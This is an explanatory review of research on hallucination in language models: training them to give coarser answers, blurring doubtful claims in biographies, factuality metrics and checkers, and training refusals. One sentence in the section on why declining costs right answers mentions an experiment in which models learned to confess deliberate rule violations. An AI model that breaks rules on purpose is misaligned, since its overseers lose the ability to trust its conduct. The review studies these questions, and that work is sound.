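Training gave the three smaller models their best scores on dates, though LFM did no better with training than with a fixed cut at the century. The test set contains only a tenth of the people. Allowing for chance, training clearly beat the best fixed cut only for Ministral on dates and for LFM and Qwen on places. For Gemma, the fixed cut clearly did better on dates.

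For Ministral and Qwen, DRAG was stronger than training on places. But it made Ministral's dates worse, and some of LFM's combined answers just repeated parts of the prompt. Each model had to combine its own 20 answers, which is harder than answering one short question and may have been too hard for the smallest models.

The prompts barely changed the smaller models' scores on dates. Asking for a broader answer worsened Ministral's scores on places but gave Gemma the best result of any method there. PaLM 2 also gave many more coarse answers when Yona and colleagues used a similar prompt, asking for a level of detail "that fits your uncertainty", than it did with ordinary prompting. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses almost the same wording and adds a version with an explicit confidence threshold. Such requests may work better with more capable models, but Gemma is the only large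 model in this comparison, and DRAG, training and the fixed cut all gave it better scores on dates than prompting did.

How much training appears to help also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a false date or place scored 0 instead of −1, Qwen's average mark for dates would fall slightly after training, from 0.59 to 0.57, and all four models would score lower on places than before. Ministral is the clearest example. Its share of wrong places fell from 56% to 6%, but it gave no answer to 62% of the questions, and many of its correct answers were very coarse.

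### Gemma's lost abstentions

To see whether the trained models had learned a general habit, Ellinger and Groh tested them on four kinds of GRANOLA-EQ question that were absent from training. These asked for a work's author, a person's spouse, a thing's owner and a musician's record label. The answers don't have a neat scale like days, months and years. An automatic marker accepted correct answers at any level of detail. The table shows percentages.

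| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B | Original | 6.8 | 92.8 | 0.4 |
| | Trained | 38.3 | 48.5 | 13.2 |
| Ministral 3B | Original | 11.6 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| | Trained | 36.3 | 58.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 9B | Original | 20.3 | 79.2 | 0.5 |
| | Trained | 52.8 | 44.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 31B | Original | 25.4 | 23.7 | 50.9 |
| | Trained | 36.2 | 61.0 | 2.8 |

After training, the three smaller models gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. LFM had named Jean Racine as the author of the *Henriade*, a poem by Voltaire, but after training it answered "a French author".

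Gemma's accuracy also rose by about 11 points, which would count as an improvement if accuracy were the only measure, but its wrong answers more than doubled. It declined half the questions before training and almost none afterwards. Of the questions it didn't get right, it answered 32% wrongly before training and 96% afterwards.

Ellinger and Groh suspect that their rule of 16 matching answers out of 20 made Gemma more likely to answer even when its attempts disagreed, but they didn't train it with a stricter rule. Gemma's training set probably contributed too, because only about 2% of its targets were "I don't know", compared with 21% of LFM's. Gemma was trained on questions about famous people, whose dates and places it could nearly always state consistently, and then tested on much less familiar books and musicians. Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model in this position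 will guess in the style of its training answers.

Training was more likely to make an answer coarser when the original model had been less confident in it. Ellinger and Groh measured confidence by the probability the original model gave to the words of its answer, then compared the least confident quarter of answers with the most confident. On the new GRANOLA-EQ questions, the odds that training made Qwen's answer coarser were 11 times as high in the least confident quarter. For LFM on SimpleQA, they were only 1.3 times as high. Every model showed the pattern on every test, although the pattern was least certain on TruthfulQA, where a model may be confident of a popular mistake. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, Ellinger and Groh measured only whether answers became coarser, not whether more of them were true.

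It is hard to judge which of two free-form answers is coarser, and two people who compared 200 pairs initially agreed on only 68% of them. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) measure coarseness automatically by estimating where words lie between specific and general. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "the United States" raises the score to 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. On its own, the score agreed only modestly with the human judgments. Adding a word count improved the agreement, and another language model came closer still.

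### Why "an author" wins

The result least favorable to coarse answers comes from comparing the models' answers with fixed replies that contain no knowledge. Ellinger and Groh wrote one such reply for each kind of question, such as "[the book] was written by an author" or "[the person] was married to someone". In their comparison, a correct answer ranks above an abstention, and an abstention ranks above a wrong answer. If both answers are correct, the more specific one ranks higher.

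| Model | Original model wins | Trained model wins | Generic reply beats trained model | Tie with trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM 1.2B | 7% | 33% | 62% | 5% |
| Ministral 3B | 12% | 34% | 64% | 2% |
| Qwen 9B | 20% | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Gemma 31B | 25% | 32% | 64% | 4% |

The generic reply won more often than it lost against every model, before and after training. This was likely because the rule always counts the reply as correct. "An author" can lose only to an answer that is both correct and more specific, and it wins whenever the model is wrong or declines to answer. To win more often than it lost, a model would have to give correct, more specific answers to more questions than it gets wrong or leaves unanswered.

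The rule also ignores how much better one answer is than another. A model that names the right author for four books out of ten and the wrong author for the other six loses six to four to the reply "an author", although that reply doesn't help anyone find a book. A scoring scheme based on informativeness would give the generic reply roughly zero, the same as "I don't know". The comparison shows that a rule that puts avoiding errors first must also require some minimum level of information, or the least informative true answer will score best, but it doesn't prove that people would prefer generic answers.

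The ties point to a weakness in the trained models. In 19% of cases, Qwen's answer was correct but no more specific than the fixed generic reply. Its accuracy on these questions rose by about 33 points, but its share of answers that were both correct and more specific than that reply rose by only 13. More than half of the apparent improvement came from answers that anyone could have given without knowing the book or the person. More of LFM's gain came from answers more specific than the generic reply, which accounted for 26 of its 32 extra points.

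### Coarse answers with a target accuracy

Ellinger and Groh's rule of 16 out of 20 gives no estimate of how often the resulting answers will be true. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) instead choose the level of detail to meet a stated accuracy. Their main test used SimpleQA and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers each question 100 times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
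2. Starting with the most common answer, the system adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for example, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together.
3. GPT-4o writes a vaguer claim for each set that should cover every answer in the set and exclude the rest.
4. The researchers check the claims on half the questions, whose true answers they know, and work out how many of the 100 attempts a claim must cover to reach the target accuracy. They then use that number for the other half.

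Asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kyiv. The system widened this to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine.

Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and results on the second half of the questions stayed close to the guaranteed minimum. The guarantee applies to the average over many similar questions, so a reader can't use it to judge how likely any one answer is to be true. Zhang, Li and Bastani (2024), in *Conformal Structured Prediction*, apply a related method to questions whose answer is a year. The method returns a few ranges of years that should contain the correct year with a chosen probability.

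Jiang and colleagues report that their small model was more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. But they changed the marking instructions to accept any true generalisation, so "Somebody wrote it" counts as a correct answer to who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4o was marked under the original rules, which require the author's name, so the two scores aren't comparable. The new marking also doesn't measure informativeness, so a generic answer counts as much as a useful coarse one.

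Asking a model directly for a vaguer claim worked less well. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and its answers didn't match the requested level of confidence. Jiang and colleagues then trained a version of Llama 3 on their rewritten claims. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" and asked for a somewhat confident claim, the trained model kept only the year, 1994. Asked for a more confident claim, it wrote that he was born on a day that isn't a typical birthdate, which is useless and not obviously true.

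### Rewarding detail as well as truth

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) addresses the older worry that models may give less detail than they could. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in the United States when it could have named Honolulu. The paper's training method therefore rewards correct detail while still discouraging errors.

In the first stage, the model answers a question that has a list of correct answers at different levels of detail. If its answer is correct but not the most specific, the training target is an answer from the next more specific level. If its answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh's method, by contrast, uses only details that the model already gives consistently or recognises. Supplying more specific answers risks teaching the model facts it lacks, the problem that Gekhman and colleagues studied.

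The second stage rewards a correct answer at level *j* with 1/√*j*, where level 1 is the finest. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If the levels were day, month, year, decade and century, the year would earn 0.58, close to Ellinger and Groh's 0.54. The century would earn 0.45, more than twice their 0.18, because the reward depends on an answer's position in the list rather than how much it narrows the date.

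On GRANOLA questions, training raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 61.1% to 74.8% and its informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 56.7% and informativeness from 37.5 to 51.9. Without training, prompting the larger model to give the most informative answer, or no answer if it didn't know, raised accuracy to 71.2% and informativeness to 56.8. Training therefore improved on the prompt more in informativeness (7.4 points) than in accuracy (3.6 points).

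Cohen and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary question sets without lists of coarser answers. The table shows their results, converted to numbers per 100 questions. PopQA's questions cover subjects of varying popularity.

| Model and test | Version | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, TriviaQA | Original | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| | Trained | 41 | 23 | 36 |
| Llama 1B, PopQA | Original | 35 | 65 | 0 |
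| | Trained | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | Original | 54 | 47 | 0 |
| | Trained | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| Llama 8B, PopQA | Original | 39 | 62 | 0 |
| | Trained | 36 | 19 | 45 |

Wrong answers fell by roughly half or more in every case, but right answers also became slightly less common. Most of the improvement here came from declining to answer rather than from choosing a better level of detail. Model size made no consistent difference to how often the trained models guessed. Of the TriviaQA questions they didn't get right, both models gave wrong answers to just under 40%. On PopQA, the figure was 49% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one.

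Rewarding detail may also have caused some errors. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes and found that the original model had also been wrong on 84% of those questions. In another 13%, the new answer was much longer than the old one. They suspect that the models had learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness, which would leave more room for false details.

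## Blurring doubtful details in biographies and other long answers

When asked for a birthday, a model can give the date, give a less specific answer or decline to answer. A biography contains dozens of claims, and the model may have high confidence in some and low confidence in others. Withholding the whole biography because of one doubtful date would also withhold all the correct claims, and even deleting a single sentence can remove several true facts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

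### Checking a biography claim by claim

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, which are short statements with one piece of information each. Other annotators labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. A biography's FActScore is the fraction of all its facts that are supported, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write.

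| System | Declined | Facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI (with web search) | 9.3% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. In all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the beginning, a drop that tests with one-line answers can't detect. Biographies tend to open with nationality and profession, which appear often in training text, and an early mistake can lead to later ones.

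Some of the errors were hallucinated specifics that a less specific claim would have avoided. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on November 25, 2023. Wikipedia gives November 2020, so "in the 2020s" would have been true.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic checker that finds relevant Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether they support each fact. Its best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. The checker was less reliable on individual facts than on average scores, where some of its mistakes cancelled out.

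The 12 models scored automatically include three Alpaca models, with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. All three answered every prompt and wrote about 17 facts per biography, so the larger models' higher accuracy probably came from differences in knowledge.

A model's readiness to answer may instead come from the model that produced its training answers. Alpaca was trained on the output of InstructGPT, which answered almost every request. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and its two versions declined 9% and 23% of requests, compared with 16% for ChatGPT in the same test. This pattern fits Kang and colleagues' finding that models learn how to respond from their training answers, though two model families are too few to prove that readiness to answer is copied this way.

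### Perfect scores for saying little

FActScore measures *precision*, the share of a model's claims that are true, and does not account for how many claims the model makes. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both scored about 40%, but Vicuna made about 46 claims per biography and Alpaca about 17. Each Vicuna biography therefore had roughly 18 true and 27 false claims, compared with roughly 7 true and 10 false for Alpaca.

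*Core* (2024) gives the extreme example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and has perfect precision. To prevent this, it counts only informative claims that don't repeat one another. This still doesn't detect omissions. Min and colleagues show an accurate paragraph about Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend reporting the number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the precision score.

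The the way a test scores empty answers can greatly change a method's measured precision. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares training methods under shared rules, which give zero precision to an answer without any claims. On one test, a method called FAITH scored 0.101 under this rule and 0.781 when the empty answers were left out, which implies that about 87% of its answers made no checkable claim.

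In 2024 Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues introduced a test, LongFact, and a checker, SAFE. LongFact's open-ended questions ask for detailed answers on many subjects, such as astronomy and biology. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE uses a model to split each answer into claims that make sense on their own. The model searches Google five times for each claim, reading the short extracts from each search before writing the next query. It then decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE never opens the web pages, so it can miss evidence in a table or footnote.

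The LongFact team also proposed a score that rewards quantity, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *N* the number of unsupported ones, and *K* the number of true facts a reader wants. Then

precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall = the smaller of *S*/*K* and 1

and the final score is their harmonic mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). If *K* is 40, an answer with five true claims and no false ones has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.125, and scores 0.22. An answer with 30 true and 10 false claims scores 0.75.

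This penalizes short answers but not vague ones, since an answer with forty different true but trivial claims would score 1. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compares an answer with a list of relevant facts taken from documents about the question, so trivial claims don't raise recall.

### One sentence about Amelia Earhart

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv propose *Selective Abstraction*, which makes doubtful claims vaguer and leaves the others unchanged. One of their examples is the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". The confidence figures below are invented to show the steps.

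1. The model splits the sentence into three claims: Earhart was American, Earhart was an aviator, and Earhart was born on July 24, 1897.
2. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. Suppose it gives 98, 99 and 60.
3. With a threshold of 85, only the birth date is too doubtful. The model writes a series of vaguer versions, each of which follows from the one before, and rates those too.
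4. The system keeps the most specific version above the threshold. If no version qualifies, it drops the claim.
5. The model turns the selected claims back into ordinary text.

| Version of the birth date | Confidence | Outcome at a threshold of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| July 24, 1897 | 60 | Too doubtful |
| July 1897 | 70 | Too doubtful |
| 1897 | 88 | Kept |
| The 1890s | 96 | Vaguer than necessary |
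| The 19th century | 99 | Vaguer than necessary |

The new sentence is "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897". A threshold of 95 would give "born in the 1890s", and a threshold of 50 would keep the full date. Deleting the doubtful claim would leave only "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator". The original date was correct, so blurring it to the year removes a true day and month without preventing an error.

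The same approach works for details other than dates. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Without the words "very first", the claim would have been true.

Making claims vaguer and rebuilding the text from them could each introduce new errors. The researchers read 582 vaguer versions and found that 96.2% were less specific than the previous version and followed from it. They also used a language model to compare rebuilt texts with the selected claims. In this comparison, 95.6% of the claims were intact, about 2% had lost some detail, and about 2% were missing.

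### Risk, coverage and retained information

*Risk* is the share of claims in the final text that the evidence doesn't support. *Coverage* is the amount of information in the final text divided by the amount in the original.

To measure the information in a claim, Goren and colleagues use the same formula as Ellinger and Groh do for places, but apply it to any kind of claim. For a claim about a person, if *E* is the number of all people and *C* the number who fit the claim, then

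information = 1 − log(*C*) / log(*E*)

The counts come from Wikidata, which lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Alan Turing was born in London" therefore contains 0.39 units of information, and "Alan Turing was born in England" contains 0.28, so replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information. "Alan Turing is a person" scores zero because everyone listed is a person.

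The information in a text is the sum of the information in each of its different claims. This sum includes false claims, so replacing a false birthday with the correct year lowers coverage even though the reader loses no true information. The sum also counts overlapping claims, such as "born in London" and "born in England", separately.

Wikidata also represents the world imperfectly. When an AI agent with web access estimated the same numbers for 500 claims, the resulting scores were within 0.05 of the Wikidata-based ones only about half the time. The two sets correlated at 0.75, which is good enough for comparing methods but not for judging a single claim.

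A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, shows how the threshold works in practice.

| Threshold | Birth details | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | August 4, 1899, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 69.8% | 100% |
| 75 | The 1890s, in St. Paul, Minnesota | 38.2% | 68.2% |
| 98 | The 1890s | 16.7% | 17.9% |

Cukor was born on July 7, 1899, in New York. The lower threshold corrected the date but left the wrong city. The higher threshold removed both errors, along with most of the biography. What remained included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult".

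### Five models and seven alternatives

Raising the threshold step by step produces a curve of risk against coverage. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* adds up the risk along this curve, so a smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. Goren and colleagues compared the areas for blurring and deletion, using the same confidence ratings for both. They tested both methods on the 183 FActScore biographies and 76 LongFact questions, and checked every claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100.

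| Model | Biographies: deletion | Biographies: blurring | Reduction | LongFact: deletion | LongFact: blurring | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11.25% |
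| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 9.93% |

Blurring did better than deletion in all ten comparisons. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, and the averages were 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for LongFact. The 35.61% is measured against deletion, not the unedited text, so it doesn't mean that the biographies had 35.61% fewer errors than before. It is a relative change in an area that covers many thresholds, including strict ones that few people would choose. In absolute terms, GPT-5.2's area fell by only about 4 points, while gpt-oss-120b's fell by nearly 16.

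The closest competing method also split the text into claims, but had the model rewrite each doubtful claim once instead of producing a series of vaguer versions. Selective Abstraction's area was on average 7.13% smaller for biographies and 8.28% smaller for LongFact, though it was slightly larger in one of the ten comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from revising claims one at a time, whatever the exact method.

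The other five alternatives each produce one text instead of a curve, so the researchers compared risk at the same coverage. The table shows how many percentage points higher the risk was with each alternative than with Selective Abstraction, averaged over the five models.

| Alternative | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a level of detail that fits the model's uncertainty | 12.02 | 9.61 |
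| Ask the model to revise its whole answer | 11.15 | 4.47 |
| Ask for four rounds of revision | 19.47 | 18.45 |
| Combine five answers (DRAG) | 16.17 | 26.07 |
| Have the model write and answer its own checking questions | 15.56 | 20.59 |

Some individual results were much closer than the averages. On LongFact, asking GPT-5.2 to revise its whole answer gave a risk within 0.04 points of Selective Abstraction's. For gpt-oss-20b, a single revision was about two points better than Selective Abstraction.

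### Methods that delete doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete claims from an answer so that it meets a stated level of reliability. One of their examples is the statement that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th US president. Their method can remove the false birthplace and keep the presidency. Selective Abstraction could have replaced "Idaho" with "the United States", which would make the statement true because Lincoln was born in Kentucky.

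The method needs a set of answers whose claims people have already checked. For each answer, it finds the confidence threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose there are 99 such answers and the aim is for 90% of new answers to be free of false claims. The formula is to sort the thresholds and take number

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where *n* is the number of checked answers, α is the tolerated failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the system uses the 90th smallest threshold. Like the guarantee of Jiang and colleagues, this one holds only on average over similar questions.

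Goren and colleagues use a similar calculation to choose a threshold, but they set a target for the share of unsupported claims rather than for whole answers. The two targets differ greatly for long texts. If each of 50 claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To raise that chance to 90%, each claim would need about a 99.8% chance of being true.

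Deletion can also leave a claim without the context it depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps the dependencies between claims in step-by-step reasoning, so that deleting a step also deletes the conclusions that depend on it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that a reliable map may not be available in practice. The problem seems smaller in biographies. Among 619 claims in ten biographies, Goren and colleagues found 114 such dependencies, and blurring left only four claims unclear.

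Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a model to leave out doubtful claims without separate editing. They had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model write biographies and rate each claim as true or false. They deleted its least confident claims until the share of supported claims reached a target, such as 80%, and trained the model on the shortened biographies and their targets. A user could then state the target in the prompt. The table shows how many of the model's biographies of 183 new people met the target.

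| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At the strictest setting, 23.6% of the trained model's biographies (about 43) contained only verified facts. Neither alternative produced any that did. The trained model's other biographies each had at least one unsupported claim, so a user who asked for complete accuracy usually didn't get it.

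The trained model did worse on the easier targets. An entirely correct biography also meets the 80% target, so users who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%. A biography with a single true fact would also pass, so it is essential to count the facts as well. Gong and colleagues report that, at similar accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained slightly more facts than those from prompting alone. They suggest using more varied edits in future, not only deletion.

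### False references over several turns

These biographies are single replies, but Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test conversations, in which a model also sees its own earlier answers. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three answers.

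Outside programming, models must cite a source for each factual claim. The checker takes up to five claims from each answer and opens the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In one example, an answer claimed that SimpleQA covers "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but SimpleQA's answers are meant never to change. The claim would have passed without "and time-sensitive knowledge".

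Unsupported details were much more common than faulty references. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without web search, 38.6% of its claims had a faulty reference and 83.9% had content that the source didn't support. Web search lowered these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%.

Hallucination rates in law, research and medicine rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, and found that models later repeated some false references from the first turn. GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of 166 false references, or about 20%. Most other models repeated between 4% and 13%.

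Repetition probably explains only part of the rise, because most false references didn't reappear in later answers. The questions also change from turn to turn. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. Correcting the first answer and checking whether later ones improve would test the explanation better. Blurring or deleting doubtful claims after each turn might also help, but HalluHard doesn't test that.

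Within each family, larger or more capable models had lower average hallucination rates on HalluHard. The rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus 4.5. Haiku had a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience because it declined questions, but HalluHard measures only the claims a model makes.

Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims stops models from scoring better by writing less. Sampling keeps the workload similar, but it still estimates precision, so a model that made five safe claims would score higher than one that made fifty claims of mixed accuracy. Models also abstained much more often when asked short questions about obscure facts, which suggests that requesting a long, referenced answer discourages them from saying "I don't know".

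### Overconfidence, unreliable checkers and lost detail

Selective Abstraction can't blur a false claim when the model's confidence in it is high. At a threshold of 99, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 changed the birthplace of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey from Oakland, California, to the United States. But it kept the claim that he was the 14th player chosen in the 2009 draft, although he was the 7th. The method used the model's stated confidence because, at least for gpt-oss-120b, this separated true claims from false ones better than the alternatives tried.

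The measured benefit also depends on the fact-checker. Goren and colleagues compared theirs with human labels for 500 claims. Of the claims it accepted, 92% were supported, and it accepted 90.5% of all supported claims. But it used only Wikipedia and treated missing evidence like a contradiction. If Wikipedia gives someone's birth year but not the full date, blurring a correct birth date to the year lowers the measured risk without removing any error.

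The choice of evidence used to check answers can greatly change the measured error rate. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% for GPT-5 models on LongFact. In the Wikipedia-based test, the average risk for GPT-5.2 on LongFact questions was at least 12%, even with blurring. The models and questions weren't identical, but a newer model is unlikely to be twelve times worse.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* finds similar problems with another checker, VeriScore. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims were true. Running it twice on the same answers gave identical lists of claims less than half the time. When biographies were checked against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the evidence first retrieved, precision fell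 by about 20 points for methods that write long answers, and the ranking of methods changed.

Editing also takes time. For ten biographies, gpt-oss-120b took an average of 109 seconds for an ordinary answer and 281 seconds with Selective Abstraction, even with many steps running at once. At a threshold of 80, Selective Abstraction lowered risk from 80.9% to 64.2% and kept 75.8% of the information. Letting the model reason for longer took 231 seconds and lowered risk only to 79.3%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about nine times as long with Selective Abstraction, 79.8 seconds instead of 8.5.

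A less risky answer isn't necessarily more useful. Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 100 edited answers with ordinary ones, without telling it which were edited. They took the majority of three judgments for each pair. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model's majority judgment on 25.

| Model that wrote the answers | Edited answer preferred | Tie | Ordinary answer preferred |
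|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 7 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest relative improvement over deletion, at 35.61%, but it was the only model whose ordinary answers won more often than its edited ones. In many of the cases where the ordinary answer won, the two versions were about equally correct and the ordinary one had more detail or was better organised. The edited answers won when blurring removed an important error and kept most of the substance.

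## Hedging words and refusals

A model that is unsure of a birth date can give only the year, which is more likely to be correct than the full date. It can also decline to answer, or give the full date with "probably" in front. Declining prevents false dates but also withholds some true ones. Hedging withholds neither, so its value depends on whether the model hedges the dates that are more likely to be wrong and on how readers use the hedge.

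### Why declining costs right answers

A model can decline at the right moments only if its confidence score is lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones. The usual measure is *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and a score unrelated to correctness gives 0.5.

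Suppose a model gives three right birthdays, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The right answer has the higher score in four of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.67. A confidence cutoff high enough to withhold the wrong birthday at 0.8 also withholds two of the three right ones.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can lose right answers when it withholds wrong ones. If it assigns 60% confidence to each of 100 answers, it can only give all 100 or withhold all 100, including the 60 that are right.

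Yona and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, simulated 25,000 answers, three quarters of them right, to measure how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones. Right answers tended to have high confidence scores and wrong ones low scores, but the two groups overlapped heavily, with an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. To cut wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5%, the simulated model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

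The table converts their results to numbers per 100 questions. The row for 0.5 shows the result of withholding answers at random.

| AUROC | Right answers lost | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, answering everything | 0% | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | 5 | under 24 |

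Even then, the model with an AUROC of 0.71 is wrong in 5 of the 41 answers it still gives, or about one in eight. With the same score distributions, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean withholding about 97% of the correct ones.

In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate true answers from false ones perfectly. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate rule violations but not hallucinations, as one would expect if the models couldn't detect their own false beliefs. Other researchers think models contain a stronger signal of truth that better methods could extract.

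The simulation shows how the loss of right answers arises, but its exact size depends on the shape of the score distributions, which AUROC doesn't fully describe. Leading models may also have improved. Yona and colleagues pointed out that no model on a chart of SimpleQA Verified results combined high accuracy with few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's later results on AA-Omniscience come close to that combination, but AA-Omniscience is a different test and doesn't measure how many right answers the model withheld.

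### Training models to refuse

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple way to teach a model to refuse. The researchers first have the model answer every training question and check its answers. They then train it on the correct answer to each question, followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. When the trained model adds "I am unsure" to a new answer, that answer counts as withheld.

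They measured success by *average precision*, which ranks a model's answers from most to least confident and averages the share of right answers above successive cut-offs. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's overall accuracy. Each cell in the table gives the score for ordinary fine-tuning, then for R-Tuning. ParaRel is a set of factual questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options.

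| Test | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects in training | 92.9 → 93.2 | 93.3 → 93.6 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 68.4 → 69.4 | 78.1 → 74.6 | 64.1 → 77.3 |
| MMLU, subjects in training | 24.2 → 25.0 | 58.2 → 59.1 | 51.9 → 68.9 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 26.1 → 24.8 | 66.4 → 68.7 | 67.4 → 77.4 |

The largest model gained 10 to 17 points in three of the four tests, while the smallest hardly changed. On MMLU the smallest model scored about as well as guessing, so it had few known answers to rank above the others. Part of the largest model's gain came from avoiding the damage done by ordinary fine-tuning, which had left it behind the 7-billion-parameter model in two of those three tests.

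A variant sorts the questions without using correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers get the "I am unsure" label. In all twelve comparisons, this training ranked answers better than fine-tuning a model normally and then measuring how often ten of its answers agreed at test time. A model can therefore learn to express doubt while answering a question only once.

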